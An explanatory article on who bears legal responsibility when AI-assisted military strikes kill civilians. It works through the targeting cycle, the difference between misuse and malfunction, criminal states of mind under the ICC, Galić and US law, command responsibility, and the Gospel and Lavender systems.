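# Responsibility for civilian harm from AI-assisted strikes: deliberate human decisions and system errors

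## How an AI-assisted strike is decided and where civilian harm enters

An AI-assisted strike is a military attack in which AI software helped find, rank or recommend the target. Armed forces adopt such software because satellites, drones and phone networks produce more material than human analysts can read. Civilian deaths may result from a human plan that the software carried out as intended, from a software error, or from something in between, such as an old record that nobody updated or a check that somebody rushed. The question of who is responsible for each kind of death became urgent in 2026, after a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed scores of children during a war in which US forces were using AI tools to help find targets.

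The law of war covers all means and methods of warfare, including software, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) confirms in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI. The ICRC also holds that humans, never machines, remain legally responsible for the use of force. It is harder to determine which humans are responsible. *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026), an opinion article in Small Wars Journal, describes a hypothetical system that mistakes a hospital for a command centre and recommends attacking it. Responsibility might fall on the commander who accepted the recommendation under time pressure, the analyst who could not see the data behind it, or the programmer who wrote the algorithm years earlier.

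### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An AI decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets for people who then decide whether to strike. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets itself. The US Department of Defense defines it as a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Such a weapon does not have to be sophisticated or even contain AI, and some people count landmines as autonomous weapons.

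*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) explains that the practical difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems is how a mistake reaches a civilian. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes no harm until a person accepts the result and acts on it. Safety then depends on whether that person can challenge, correct or disregard the software's output.

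With a human in the loop, no strike goes ahead until someone approves it; with a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervisor stops it. The American Patriot air-defence missile can operate either way. In manual mode, an operator decides whether to fire at a target that the system has detected and selected. In "auto-fire" mode, the system fires by itself, and a supervising operator can only intervene. Because the hardware is the same in both modes, Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's category depends on configuration, rules of engagement and command as well as on the machine. They add that a decision-support system can in effect become an autonomous weapon if its operators approve whatever it recommends.

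Official language does little to define the boundary. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2023 policy requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That is looser than a rule that someone must approve each strike, and the phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A stricter standard, meaningful human control, requires people to have the understanding, time and authority to answer for the result. Different groups still attach different meanings to "autonomous weapons" and routinely confuse the narrower labels, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026). The US wording may have changed since 2023. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a presidential memorandum of 5 June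 had ordered an update of the policy directive, and his office gave the deadline as 90 days.

### What the law asks of an attacker

An attacker has the same three duties whatever tools it uses. They appear in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and the ICRC also considers them customary law, which binds even states that never ratified the protocol.

Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives. Civilians and civilian buildings may never be the target.

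When the target is lawful, proportionality still forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker's decision is judged on what they could expect when they made it, so civilian deaths that nobody had reason to expect do not make a strike disproportionate, and a strike that happens to kill nobody may still have been unlawful to launch.

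The duty to take precautions requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit harm to civilians, for instance by choosing a smaller bomb or a different hour. What is feasible depends on the time and means available, so software arguably raises the standard. An army that can search for nearby schools in seconds will struggle to argue that it had no time to check for them.

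### One target, from first data to damage assessment

Militaries divide the targeting cycle, or kill chain, in different ways. *Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018), a US manual on targeting, has six phases, from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the attack, and staffs may work on several at once. The hypothetical case below uses eight smaller steps to separate what the software does from what people do.

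Two neighbouring states are at war. One fires rockets from a border town, and a commander on the other side has ordered his staff to cut off the supply of rockets. A two-storey furniture workshop stands on the edge of the town.

The attacking army's software first collects satellite pictures, drone video, phone locations and intercepted calls, and it translates the calls. People choose which districts to watch and which phones to follow. The workshop draws attention because a caller mentions "the long ones" arriving there on Thursday, which could mean rockets or timber. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional strike scenario by the civilian harm monitoring group Airwars, describes an analyst who wants to question a machine translation but cannot read the dialect. The duty translator is unavailable, so the analyst has to trust the software. The enemy can also deliberately feed the sensors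 false signals.

In the detection step, software compares each new satellite picture with earlier ones and flags what has changed. It finds trucks at the workshop after dark on three nights out of seven, and image recognition labels their loads as crates. An analyst looks at the alert and keeps it open. Airwars explains that algorithms like these may struggle to tell a threat from ordinary variation. A carpenter who delivers wardrobes at night to avoid the shelling would produce much the same pictures. Because the software flags only changes, it also raises no alert for a bus that drops children next door every morning, as it did the week before.

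So far the software has only processed intelligence. At nomination, it proposes something to attack. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), a paper on military terminology, treats this use separately because it brings its own problems. The system combines the phone call, the trucks and the phones of two known rocket crewmen into a score of 0.83 for "weapons store". The staff chose a threshold of 0.75, so the workshop joins the list of candidate targets. A lower threshold would flag more real weapons stores, but also more furniture workshops. The staff can't tell from the score why the crewmen's phones were there, and the men may live across the street.

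Human vetting is the first proper test of the claim. An analyst can replay the call, ask for fresh drone footage or look up where the crewmen live. The software displays the evidence behind the score, but the layout can mislead, because three indicators look like three confirmations even if all of them rest on the same phone data. The analyst may also be short of time. In Airwars's fictional scenario, the analyst has three minutes, skips the last pieces of evidence and confirms the score. Under the doctrine of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, vetting by the intelligence agencies is optional. It is for targets that a commander thinks his staff are likely to mischaracterise or that may also serve civilians, and the agencies' answer does not restrict the commander's authority to strike.

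In the legal review that follows, software searches the surroundings for protected places and estimates how many civilians the blast would reach. A lawyer then advises on whether the workshop is a lawful target and on what conditions. Palantir, a US data company, makes a real tool of this sort. Its engineers told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*) that the program searches a circle around the proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. It always checks the global no-strike list, a register of protected civilian sites. The customer chooses the radius, the other databases and the number of checks, so a search can miss protected places because someone set the radius too small.

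The estimate of civilian casualties depends heavily on the time of day. A teaching slide by Van Hoofstat (2018) shows a sample target card for a headquarters, with what appear to be casualty estimates of 250 by day and 12 by night, and an instruction to attack only at night. For the workshop, suppose the figures are nine by day, when the bakery next door is open, and one by night, so the lawyer advises a night attack. But the figures are based on the street as it was before the war. Since then, four displaced families have started sleeping in the bakery, and a night attack would now be more dangerous to civilians than a day attack.

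A commander decides whether to approve the strike. The software shows a summary with a suggested weapon and time, and the commander weighs the expected deaths against the value of the rockets. US doctrine forbids settling this by numbers alone, and it refers strikes with especially high expected civilian harm to the defence secretary or the president. Under Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine for planned attacks, the commander approves, rejects or amends a prioritised list of targets, so one decision may cover many buildings. Uncertainty also tends to be left out of what the commander is told. What reached the analyst as a score of 0.83 may reach the commander as "weapons store".

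Before the strike, the aircrew or drone operators should confirm that they have the right building and that nothing important has changed, since the approval may be two days old. Software helps them hold the aim point and follow movement. A single aircraft may find, identify and attack a fleeting target after much briefer coordination. A bomb can also miss. An autonomous weapon would select its target at this point, after humans had made the legal judgments.

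Damage assessment is the last step in the cycle. Software compares pictures from before and after the strike, and analysts judge whether the workshop is out of use, whether the weapon worked, what else it damaged and whether to attack again. A collapsed roof is easier to see from above than the people beneath it. If the analysts wrongly record dead civilians as rocket crew, the error enters the data, and night deliveries to a workshop may count as a proven sign of a weapons store in the next search.

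### Two questions about the cause

Any of the eight steps could have led to civilian deaths, and it would be hard to assign responsibility step by step. It is easier to sort cases by whether the tool performed as specified and whether the people involved foresaw the harm. The examples in the table are invented.

| | People foresaw the harm | People did not foresee the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The tool performed as specified** | The software correctly locates a sentry at home and correctly estimates that 30 neighbours will die. The commander approves the strike anyway. | The software correctly returns a 2019 record that lists a building as a barracks. The soldiers left in 2022 and a clinic moved in. Nobody checks. |
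| **The tool did not perform as specified** | An update shifts every coordinate by 80 metres. Operators report it after two bombs hit houses. The commander keeps the system running to maintain the pace of attacks. | A coding error swaps the coordinates of two buildings. The file looks correct at every check, and the bomb hits a block of flats. |

The sentry's case is planned misuse, a deliberate decision to use a working tool for a strike that is unlawful, or whose unlawful harm to civilians the decision-maker foresaw and accepted. The swapped coordinates are the clearest example of a system malfunction, in which the tool fails to meet its specification. The shifted coordinates show that people can still be responsible when a system malfunctions, because by the third strike the commander knows what the fault does.

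A strike can be lawful even when the commander expects it to kill civilians. Suppose a workshop holds 200 rockets, and the commander expects the bomb to kill one civilian, a night watchman next door. The law of war permits the strike if he has taken the feasible precautions and the death is not excessive compared with the advantage of destroying the rockets. Killing thirty neighbours to kill one sentry would almost certainly be excessive. If the purpose of the attack is to kill the neighbours, it breaches the principle of distinction, which prohibits attacks directed at civilians, however few of them die.

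Soldiers sometimes hold back even when they believe the law would allow a strike. Houston Cantwell, a retired US brigadier general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he was flying over an Afghan town one night in 2010 when gunmen there opened fire on an American convoy. He said that bombing the buildings they were firing from would have complied with the law and his rules of engagement, but would also have destroyed neighbouring buildings. He and his wingman dropped nothing, and a gunship hit the firing positions 15 minutes later. So a record that a commander expected civilian deaths does not prove a crime, though it does show that the deaths were expected.

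### When the tool is wrong as often as promised

The distinction between misuse and malfunction works badly for a tool with a known error rate. In an invented example, a program scans the phones of 100,000 people in a city, 1,000 of whom are fighters. According to its specification, it correctly flags 90 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It meets that specification, flagging 900 fighters and 990 of the 99,000 civilians. More than half of the 1,890 people on its list are therefore civilians, even though the program has not malfunctioned.

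Human vetting removes some of the civilians from the list, but not all. If reviewers keep all the fighters and remove four in every five civilians, 198 civilians remain among 1,098 approved names, or about 18 per cent. The commander cannot know which names these are, but he can know roughly how many there are if someone has measured the error rates and told him. He then foresees that the campaign will harm civilians, though not that any particular victim is one. The duty of precautions applies to each attack separately, so the error rate counts against him because it gives him a reason to doubt every name on the list.

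An error rate also holds only for the conditions in which it was measured. Blanchard and Bruun note that AI systems are prone to fail on tasks or in surroundings they weren't designed for. If testers measured the phone program in a quiet province and the army then runs it in a city full of displaced people borrowing each other's phones, the 1 per cent figure means little. It is also unclear whether the tool performed as specified, since the specification never covered that use, but people still chose to use it there.

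### When the tool is right about old data

The contrast also doesn't fit the clinic in the table, but for a different reason. The software looked up a building and returned what the record contained. An engineer examining it afterwards would find no fault, and the people involved could truthfully say they did not know a clinic was there. But somebody was supposed to keep the record current, and somebody chose to rely on it without checking the building again. Classifying the case as "worked as specified" and "not foreseen" leaves out both failures and makes the deaths look like nobody's doing.

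Armies know that no-strike lists can be out of date. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the lists as continuously updated with the latest information, but Palantir's engineers, promoting a product that adds newer sources, described the same data as sometimes out of date. A commander who relies on such a list therefore has to allow for gaps, even if he cannot know where they are. The duty to take precautions requires feasible verification, and checking a recent photograph is usually feasible when the target is a fixed building and the strike is planned days ahead.

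Much then depends on where we draw the line between the tool and its data. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US military's 2012 list of possible causes of failure in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons included malfunctions, coding errors, human error, and failures in the interaction between people and machines. The clinic case could fall under more than one of these. If the specification required the software to warn users about any record more than a year old, and no warning appeared, the tool malfunctioned. If the warning appeared and the analyst clicked past it, the failure was the analyst's. If nobody had asked the supplier for a warning, the fault lies with the people who wrote the specification, perhaps years before the strike.

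## What a prosecutor must prove about approvers and commanders

Even when investigators know whose decision led to a civilian's death, that person may not have committed a crime. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) distinguishes causation, the factual chain of events, from attribution, the judgement about who should be legally responsible. To convict a commander or programmer who contributed to an unlawful attack, a prosecutor must also show intent, knowledge or recklessness. An analyst who clicks past a warning about an old record helps to cause the deaths at the clinic, but a court would also consider his state of mind when he clicked.

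### Five states of mind

Criminal lawyers rank states of mind by how blameworthy they are. Suppose software reports that a rocket engineer is staying in a house. A commander approves a strike, and the bomb kills a family of five who have no part in the war.

If the commander wanted the family dead, he acted with purpose. If he wanted to kill only the engineer but was practically certain that the family would die, perhaps because a drone had filmed them going to bed, he acted with knowledge. He was reckless if he knew of a substantial, unjustified risk and went ahead anyway, for example if an analyst told him that the engineer's phone had not been near the house for a week and he refused to wait twenty minutes for a drone to check. He was negligent if he was unaware of the risk but a reasonable commander would have noticed it, for example if the analyst's warning was in a file that he never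 opened.

An honest mistake is a sincere but false belief about the facts, such as the belief that the engineer was at home alone. It can be reasonable or careless. The commander who never opened the file was both negligent and honestly mistaken, and legal systems differ on whether his carelessness rules out a defence of mistake.

Lawyers in continental Europe use the term *dolus eventualis* for the state of mind of someone who foresees a possible result and accepts it, whereas recklessness, in theory, requires only awareness of the risk. Commentators disagree about whether the two really differ, but *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (2021), an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Law, treats them together because they would usually cover the same facts.

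The table shows which charges each state of mind could support. *Galić* is a 2003 judgment by the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

| State of mind | Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) | Additional Protocol I, as interpreted in *Galić* | US military law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Attacking civilians | Wilfully attacking civilians | Murder |
| **Knowledge** | Launching a clearly excessive attack; disputed for attacking civilians | Wilfully attacking civilians; launching an excessive attack | Murder |
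| **Recklessness** | Probably no crime | Wilfully attacking civilians | Murder in extreme cases, otherwise involuntary manslaughter |
| **Negligence** | Only a military commander's failure to control subordinates who commit crimes | No crime by the attacker himself | Negligent homicide or dereliction of duty |
| **Honest mistake** | A defence, even if careless | A defence if a reasonable person could have made it | Usually a defence only if reasonable |

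### What the International Criminal Court requires

Two of the war crimes in Article 8 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC, fit a strike that kills civilians. One is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. The other is intentionally launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the overall military advantage. The ordinary rule of proportionality omits the word "clearly", so a strike can be unlawful without being a crime. The statute also limits the crime of excessive attack to international armed conflicts.

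Under Article 30, the default state of mind for all the crimes in the statute is intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Awareness that civilians might die does not seem to be enough.

The court's judges have disagreed about whether Article 30 includes *dolus eventualis*. In January 2007, a pre-trial chamber ruled that it does in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, according to Badar's *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute*. In September 2008, the same chamber avoided relying on the concept in the case of Germain Katanga, another militia leader. A different pre-trial chamber rejected it in 2009 in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, and in 2014 the appeals judges in Lubanga's case adopted a standard of virtual certainty. A prosecutor in The Hague who could prove only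 recklessness would therefore probably lose.

What counts as directing an attack against civilians is less clear. Marta Bo's *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* cites the 2008 Katanga decision for the view that the attacker must have direct intent. In 2019 the judges who tried Bosco Ntaganda, another Congolese militia leader, took the broader view that the crime may cover indiscriminate attacks and attacks launched without the precautions needed to spare civilians. On that view, a commander who strikes from an unchecked list might be guilty even if he hoped that every name was a fighter's. But Ntaganda's troops attacked whole villages, so the case offers little guidance on a commander who believes that each of his targets is military.

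### When a mistake is a defence

Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means that the accused lacked the required state of mind. Examples from Heller (2023), a law professor at the University of Copenhagen, include a soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance, mistaking it for an enemy tank, and a drone operator who kills mourners at a funeral, believing they are Taliban fighters. In Heller's view, neither has committed a war crime, even if the belief was grossly negligent. Case Matrix Network, which provides reference material on international criminal law, also says that gross negligence does not satisfy Article 30.

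The defence requires a belief, and someone who is unsure whether a man is a fighter may not have one. Additional Protocol I provides that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The ICRC's *Trial Judgment in the Case of the Prosecutor V. Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* records that the judges quoted this rule when they convicted Bemba. But the rule is for attackers, and at trial the prosecutor must still prove the accused's state of mind beyond reasonable doubt.

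A display that hides uncertainty may protect the person who approves a strike, because it makes an honest mistake easier to claim. A commander who sees only the words "weapons store" can more plausibly say that he had no doubts than one who sees a score of 0.83 and so knows that the system may be wrong. However, many national courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so a commander who told his staff to stop showing him the scores would be in a weaker position than one who never knew they existed.

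### Recklessness and the word "wilfully"

Article 85 of Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach, the protocol's most serious category of violation, to kill or seriously injure civilians by "wilfully" making them the object of attack. In the trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb troops besieging Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal's trial chamber held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. It took its definition from the ICRC's commentary on the protocol, which includes a person who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". Ordinary negligence is not enough. The appeals chamber upheld this interpretation in 2006. It could determine whether the commander who refused to wait twenty minutes for a drone is convicted.

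*Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* argues that the ruling is poorly supported. The trial chamber relied only on the commentary, which drew largely on its own earlier discussion of Article 11, a provision protecting prisoners and other people in enemy hands. The French text of the protocol uses *intentionnel* in Article 85 and *volontaire* in Article 11, but the commentary concluded that the two words meant the same because the English text has "wilful" in both. The paper finds the same problem in the ICRC's broader claim that people can commit war crimes recklessly, because the only case the ICRC cites for it, *Delalić*, concerned the abuse of detainees in a prison camp.

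The article also objects to using a detention standard for targeting. A guard who beats a prisoner knows the prisoner is helpless and normally has no military reason to use force. A soldier choosing targets is allowed to use force and often cannot be sure whom he is attacking.

The criticism of the sources is persuasive, but the contrast between prisons and battlefields is less persuasive for AI-assisted strikes planned in advance. Staff who work through a target list days before an attack can often resolve their doubts by waiting, but a soldier under fire cannot. For now, a finding of recklessness, like the one a UN mission made about the Minab school strike, carries more weight under *Galić* than under the Rome Statute.

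### US military law and the Kunduz hospital

The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I. It usually prosecutes its own troops under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, for ordinary offences such as murder. Killing a lawful target in combat is not an offence. Murder covers unlawful killings committed with intent to kill or through acts that show a wanton disregard for human life. Involuntary manslaughter covers culpable negligence, meaning carelessness that shows a culpable disregard for the foreseeable consequences. Negligent homicide requires only a lack of ordinary care. An officer who neglects a duty to check a target may be guilty of dereliction of duty even if nobody dies. In principle, US military prosecutors can therefore charge people whom the ICC could not convict.

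Militaries don't always prosecute people whose errors kill civilians. On 3 October 2015, a US gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. In its summary of the investigation, quoted in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, US Central Command wrote that the label "war crimes" is "typically reserved for intentional acts". The investigators had found unintentional human errors and equipment failures, so the command concluded that the attack was not a war crime. Sixteen people received administrative punishments, such as reprimands, and nobody faced a court martial.

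The summary's reasoning depends on the meaning of "intentional". Some lawyers call a result intentional only if the person wanted it, while others include results the person was practically certain would happen. Even if the conclusion about war crimes was correct, it did not rule out charges based on negligence.

### Which courts could hear a case

The Yugoslavia tribunal closed in 2017, so *Galić* is now only a precedent that other courts may follow or reject. The ICC can try crimes committed on the territory of a member state or by a member state's nationals. The United States, Israel and Russia are not members, so whether the court can try their personnel usually depends on where the strike took place.

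The International Criminal Court (ICC) claims jurisdiction over Israeli strikes in Gaza and Russian strikes in Ukraine because Palestine and Ukraine are members. Israel disputes the court's jurisdiction. In 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister, and for senior Russian officers over missile attacks on Ukraine's power grid. Afghanistan is also a member, but in 2021 the ICC prosecutor decided to focus on crimes by the Taliban and Islamic State there and gave alleged US crimes lower priority. Iran and Iraq have not joined. The court could take up the Minab strike only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, referred the matter.

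Even where the ICC has jurisdiction, it has no police force and cannot hold a trial unless the accused is present. It must also leave a case to national authorities that are genuinely investigating or prosecuting it.

If an American, Israeli or Russian officer is tried at all, it will most likely be in his own country, where the government that carried out the strike decides whether to prosecute. Ukrainian courts have tried captured Russian soldiers, and others in their absence. Some countries, such as Germany, can prosecute war crimes committed abroad by foreigners, but they generally need to have the suspect in custody, and serving heads of state and government have immunity from foreign courts.

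### One strike or a thousand

Suppose a tool is wrong about one in ten of the men it names as targets, a rate similar to one that journalists have reported for an Israeli system. A commander who knows the rate approves 1,000 strikes over three months, each on one man the tool named, without further checks. Every man named in error is a civilian.

Each strike has a 90 per cent chance of hitting a fighter. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 strikes are right is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. The commander should expect about 100 wrong strikes, and the total will almost certainly fall between 70 and 130. After only seven strikes, he is slightly more likely than not to have killed a civilian. Real errors often share a cause, such as a faulty data feed, and then the total may be much higher or lower than 100.

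A prosecutor charges the commander over strike 412, which killed a bus driver. At the ICC, she must prove that he meant to attack a civilian or was virtually certain this strike would kill one. He thought there was a 90% chance that the driver was a fighter, so the judges would probably acquit him. They could acquit him for the same reason in each of the other mistaken strikes.

Under *Galić*, a prosecutor could argue that the person who approved the strike knew about the risk and accepted it. But the *Galić* judges also held that in cases of doubt, the prosecution must show that a reasonable person could not have believed the target was a combatant. A nine-in-ten chance that the target was a combatant might support a reasonable belief, but less easily if a ten-minute drone flight would have shown him driving a bus.

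If the prosecutor could instead charge the whole campaign as one attack, she would have little trouble proving knowledge, because the commander was virtually certain that he would kill dozens of civilians. However, the crime of attacking civilians may require purpose, and he would have preferred the tool to make no errors. The crime of excessive attack requires only knowledge, but the judges would then weigh the civilian deaths against the military advantage of the whole campaign, including some 900 dead fighters, so the harm may look less excessive.

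The rules on proportionality and precautions apply to each attack, which favours judging strikes one by one. But judging each act separately seems wrong in some everyday cases. A pharmacist who sells 1,000 bottles and knows that 100 contain poison cannot defend himself by pointing out that each customer will probably live. A company that digs a long tunnel may also know from experience that some of its workers will die, but we don't call its directors murderers if they took proper safety measures, because that risk, unlike the pharmacist's, was justified. If spending an hour per strike to check a second source would have prevented 80 of the commander's 100 errors, he looks more like the pharmacist.

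The prosecutor might also charge the approval instead of the strike. If the commander signed a list of 200 names at once, he was practically certain that approving it would lead to strikes on civilians, about 20 of them. Evidence about a series of strikes can also help. The charges against Galić concerned a campaign of sniping and shelling, and the judges examined individual incidents as examples of it. How the commander responded to earlier errors matters too. Heller writes that an operator could hardly plead ignorance if he kept using an autonomous weapon that he knew had acted unpredictably before. A commander who learns that 40 of the first 400 dead were civilians and changes nothing could hardly plead ignorance either.

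### Command responsibility

A superior can also be criminally liable for crimes he neither committed nor ordered. This doctrine, command responsibility, appears in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, and ICC Forum calls it foundational to international criminal law. A prosecutor must prove each of its several elements.

The superior must have had subordinates under his effective control. Nearly all scholars agree that a machine cannot be a subordinate, according to Heller, who names Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias as exceptions. Most scholars hold that a machine cannot form a criminal intent. A commander also has a duty to punish offenders, and it makes no sense to punish a machine. The people who operate the machine can be subordinates, and the prosecutor does not have to name the culprit. In *Orić* (2006), a trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal held that it is enough to show that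 the culprits belonged to a unit under the superior's control. That would help the prosecutor if eight analysts had worked on a target file and nobody could establish which of them deleted a warning.

Command responsibility also requires that a subordinate committed a crime, so it does not cover most errors. If an analyst approved a strike on the wrong house because he honestly believed the software, he committed no war crime under the Rome Statute. The commander then had no crime to prevent or punish, however badly he ran the unit.

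The required state of mind is lower than for other crimes in the statute. A military commander is liable if he knew, or should have known (a negligence standard), that his forces were committing or about to commit crimes. Civilian superiors, such as managers at a defence contractor, must have known or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes. The negligence standard concerns subordinates' crimes, so a commander who should have known that the software was unreliable has not necessarily overlooked a crime.

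Finally, the superior must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures in his power to prevent the crimes, punish them or report them to the proper authorities. The crimes must also have resulted from his failure to exercise proper control. The ICC convicted Bemba in 2016 for crimes his militia committed in the Central African Republic, but the appeals judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because they found that the trial judges had misjudged what a commander could do from another country. In an AI-assisted campaign, these measures might include suspending the tool, adding a second reviewer or reporting an analyst who breaks the rules.

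Suppose an analyst under pressure to meet a daily quota approves names that he knows belong to civilians. His commander sees that he has approved 60 names in ten minutes and does nothing. A prosecutor could well make a case against both men. If the analyst had worked just as fast but trusted the software, the prosecutor would have no case against the commander under Article 28, even though the commander behaved the same way.

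### Orders and reckless working conditions

A commander who orders a crime is liable for the order itself. In *Blaškić* (2004), the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals chamber held that he meets the mental requirement if he gives the order while aware of a substantial likelihood that someone will commit a crime in carrying it out, even if he does not want the crime.

This test might reach a commander who never picks a target but decides how others do so. He might, for example, demand 100 new targets a day, allow twenty seconds for each review and abolish the second check. If he knows that his analysts respond by approving strikes on people they believe to be civilians, he is aware of a substantial likelihood of crimes. *Blaškić* is of little use to a prosecutor if the analysts only make more honest mistakes, because the test requires a likelihood of crimes.

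Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person can be guilty of committing a crime through someone else, even if that other person is not criminally responsible. A commander who puts someone he knows is a civilian on a target list and lets an unsuspecting analyst approve the strike can therefore be guilty although the analyst is innocent. The prosecutor must still prove that the commander himself acted with intent and knowledge, so the article does not cover a commander who was merely careless about working conditions.

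Under the tribunal's *Tadić* judgment (1999), a member of a criminal group can also be liable for other members' foreseeable crimes if he willingly took the risk of them, but only if he had already joined in a criminal purpose. A lawful bombing campaign is not such a purpose. Charges under national law, such as dereliction of duty or involuntary manslaughter, are more promising for prosecuting a commander over reckless working conditions alone.

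Bo expects prosecutions to focus more on omissions, because people who work with AI targeting systems increasingly supervise them. Courts would then have to decide which risks a supervisor could foresee and understand. When she wrote, no court had yet heard a case about war crimes committed with AI-enabled targeting.

### Heller and Bo on the accountability gap

Heller and Bo disagree about how much these gaps in the law should count against military AI. Their dispute is about criminal liability, not moral blame. Heller wrote about autonomous weapons, but much of his argument also applies to decision-support systems, since a person who honestly trusts a wrong recommendation may have no more criminal intent than someone who activates a weapon that then fails.

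Heller accepts that when an autonomous weapon kills civilians in a way that nobody foresaw, nobody is criminally responsible. He argues that ordinary warfare has the same gap in responsibility. A bombardier aims at a military base, and an unexpected wind carries some of the bombs into a residential area. A soldier fires a missile at an ammunition depot with a few civilians nearby, and dozens more arrive while the missile is in the air. Neither the bombardier nor the soldier has committed a war crime. Heller concludes that the gap is an objection to autonomous weapons only if they make such errors more often than human soldiers do.

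Heller also rejects the objection that so many people build and operate these systems that nobody can be held responsible, because having more people involved makes it more likely that at least one knew about the danger. In his example, an autonomous weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it had no idea this could happen, but the programmer knew, and Heller says a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. This is harder than he suggests, because aiding normally requires someone else to have committed a crime, and the officer has not. The Rome Statute also requires an aider to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and a programmer who merely keeps quiet about a flaw may have no such purpose.

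Bo agrees that the gap already exists, but not that it has to exist. She attributes it to laws aimed mainly at intended harm, a lack of political will, and the belief that some mistakes are inevitable. She draws on work by the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can feel blameless. The person preparing the target thinks the commander pushed for an unrealistic casualty estimate, and the commander thinks he acted on good information. Bo argues that AI makes this worse by adding layers to the decision.

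She also doubts that anyone can cleanly compare human and machine targeting. States have not agreed on an acceptable error rate, and statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. A tool's accuracy in tests may not carry over to a new battlefield. Above all, human and machine errors are often mixed. People choose the data and assumptions behind the software, and the software then influences what other people decide. If an analyst has twenty seconds to review a wrong recommendation and approves it, it makes little sense to call the error either human or machine. Courts might also blame the wrong person. Bo cites research on aviation accidents which found that responsibility stayed with pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying.

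Heller's reply, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), defends the comparison as an empirical matter. A state that wants to use an autonomous weapon must show that the weapon can comply with the law at least as well as soldiers in the same situation. Heller points to psychological research on human decisions and to statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot. He agrees with Bo that researchers need to examine humans and machines working together, but adds that trusting a machine too much is a problem only when its recommendations are wrong. When they are right, the danger is that people overrule them. The reply does not return to criminal accountability.

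Heller is right that an accountability gap alone cannot justify banning a weapon, since every army already has such a gap. But comparing the error rates of soldiers and machines can hide an increase in deaths. A staff without software might find 100 targets in a month and get 20 wrong. With software it might find 1,000 and get 100 wrong. The error rate would fall by half, but five times as many strikes would hit the wrong person, and perhaps nobody would be criminally responsible for any of them.

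Bo's point about mixed errors is especially strong for decision-support systems, because someone has approved every strike. Her remedy is harder to achieve. If courts punished every careless mistake, they would also convict soldiers who misjudged a threat in seconds under fire. A standard based on known risks would avoid that, but the ICC requires virtual certainty. Either the court's judges would have to depart from their 2014 ruling in the Lubanga case, or the member states would have to amend the statute.

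## When people plan the harm and the tool works as intended

The ICC can rarely convict anyone when an honest mistake kills civilians. Deaths that a commander foresaw should be easier to prosecute, since he can't blame them on the software. The best-documented example is Israel's bombing of Gaza after 7 October 2023, when attackers led by Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. Israeli intelligence officers used two tools, the Gospel and Lavender, to find targets for the bombing. Much of the public account comes from officers who spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military disputes a lot of it. But those officers blame many of the deaths on human decisions about whom to attack, where, and how many bystander deaths to allow.

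### The Gospel and Lavender

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other objects to attack. The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the Israeli systems, reported that it uses hundreds of algorithms to search intercepted calls, satellite pictures and social networks for signs of tunnels, rockets and other military sites. An analyst vets the suggestions, and a senior officer adds those the analyst approves to a "target bank". Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day.

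+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by an Israeli-Palestinian news site, draws on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. They said that the Lavender software learned the characteristics of known members of the military wings of Hamas and the smaller Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise the score. Other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on Lavender's list and alerted an officer when they went home.

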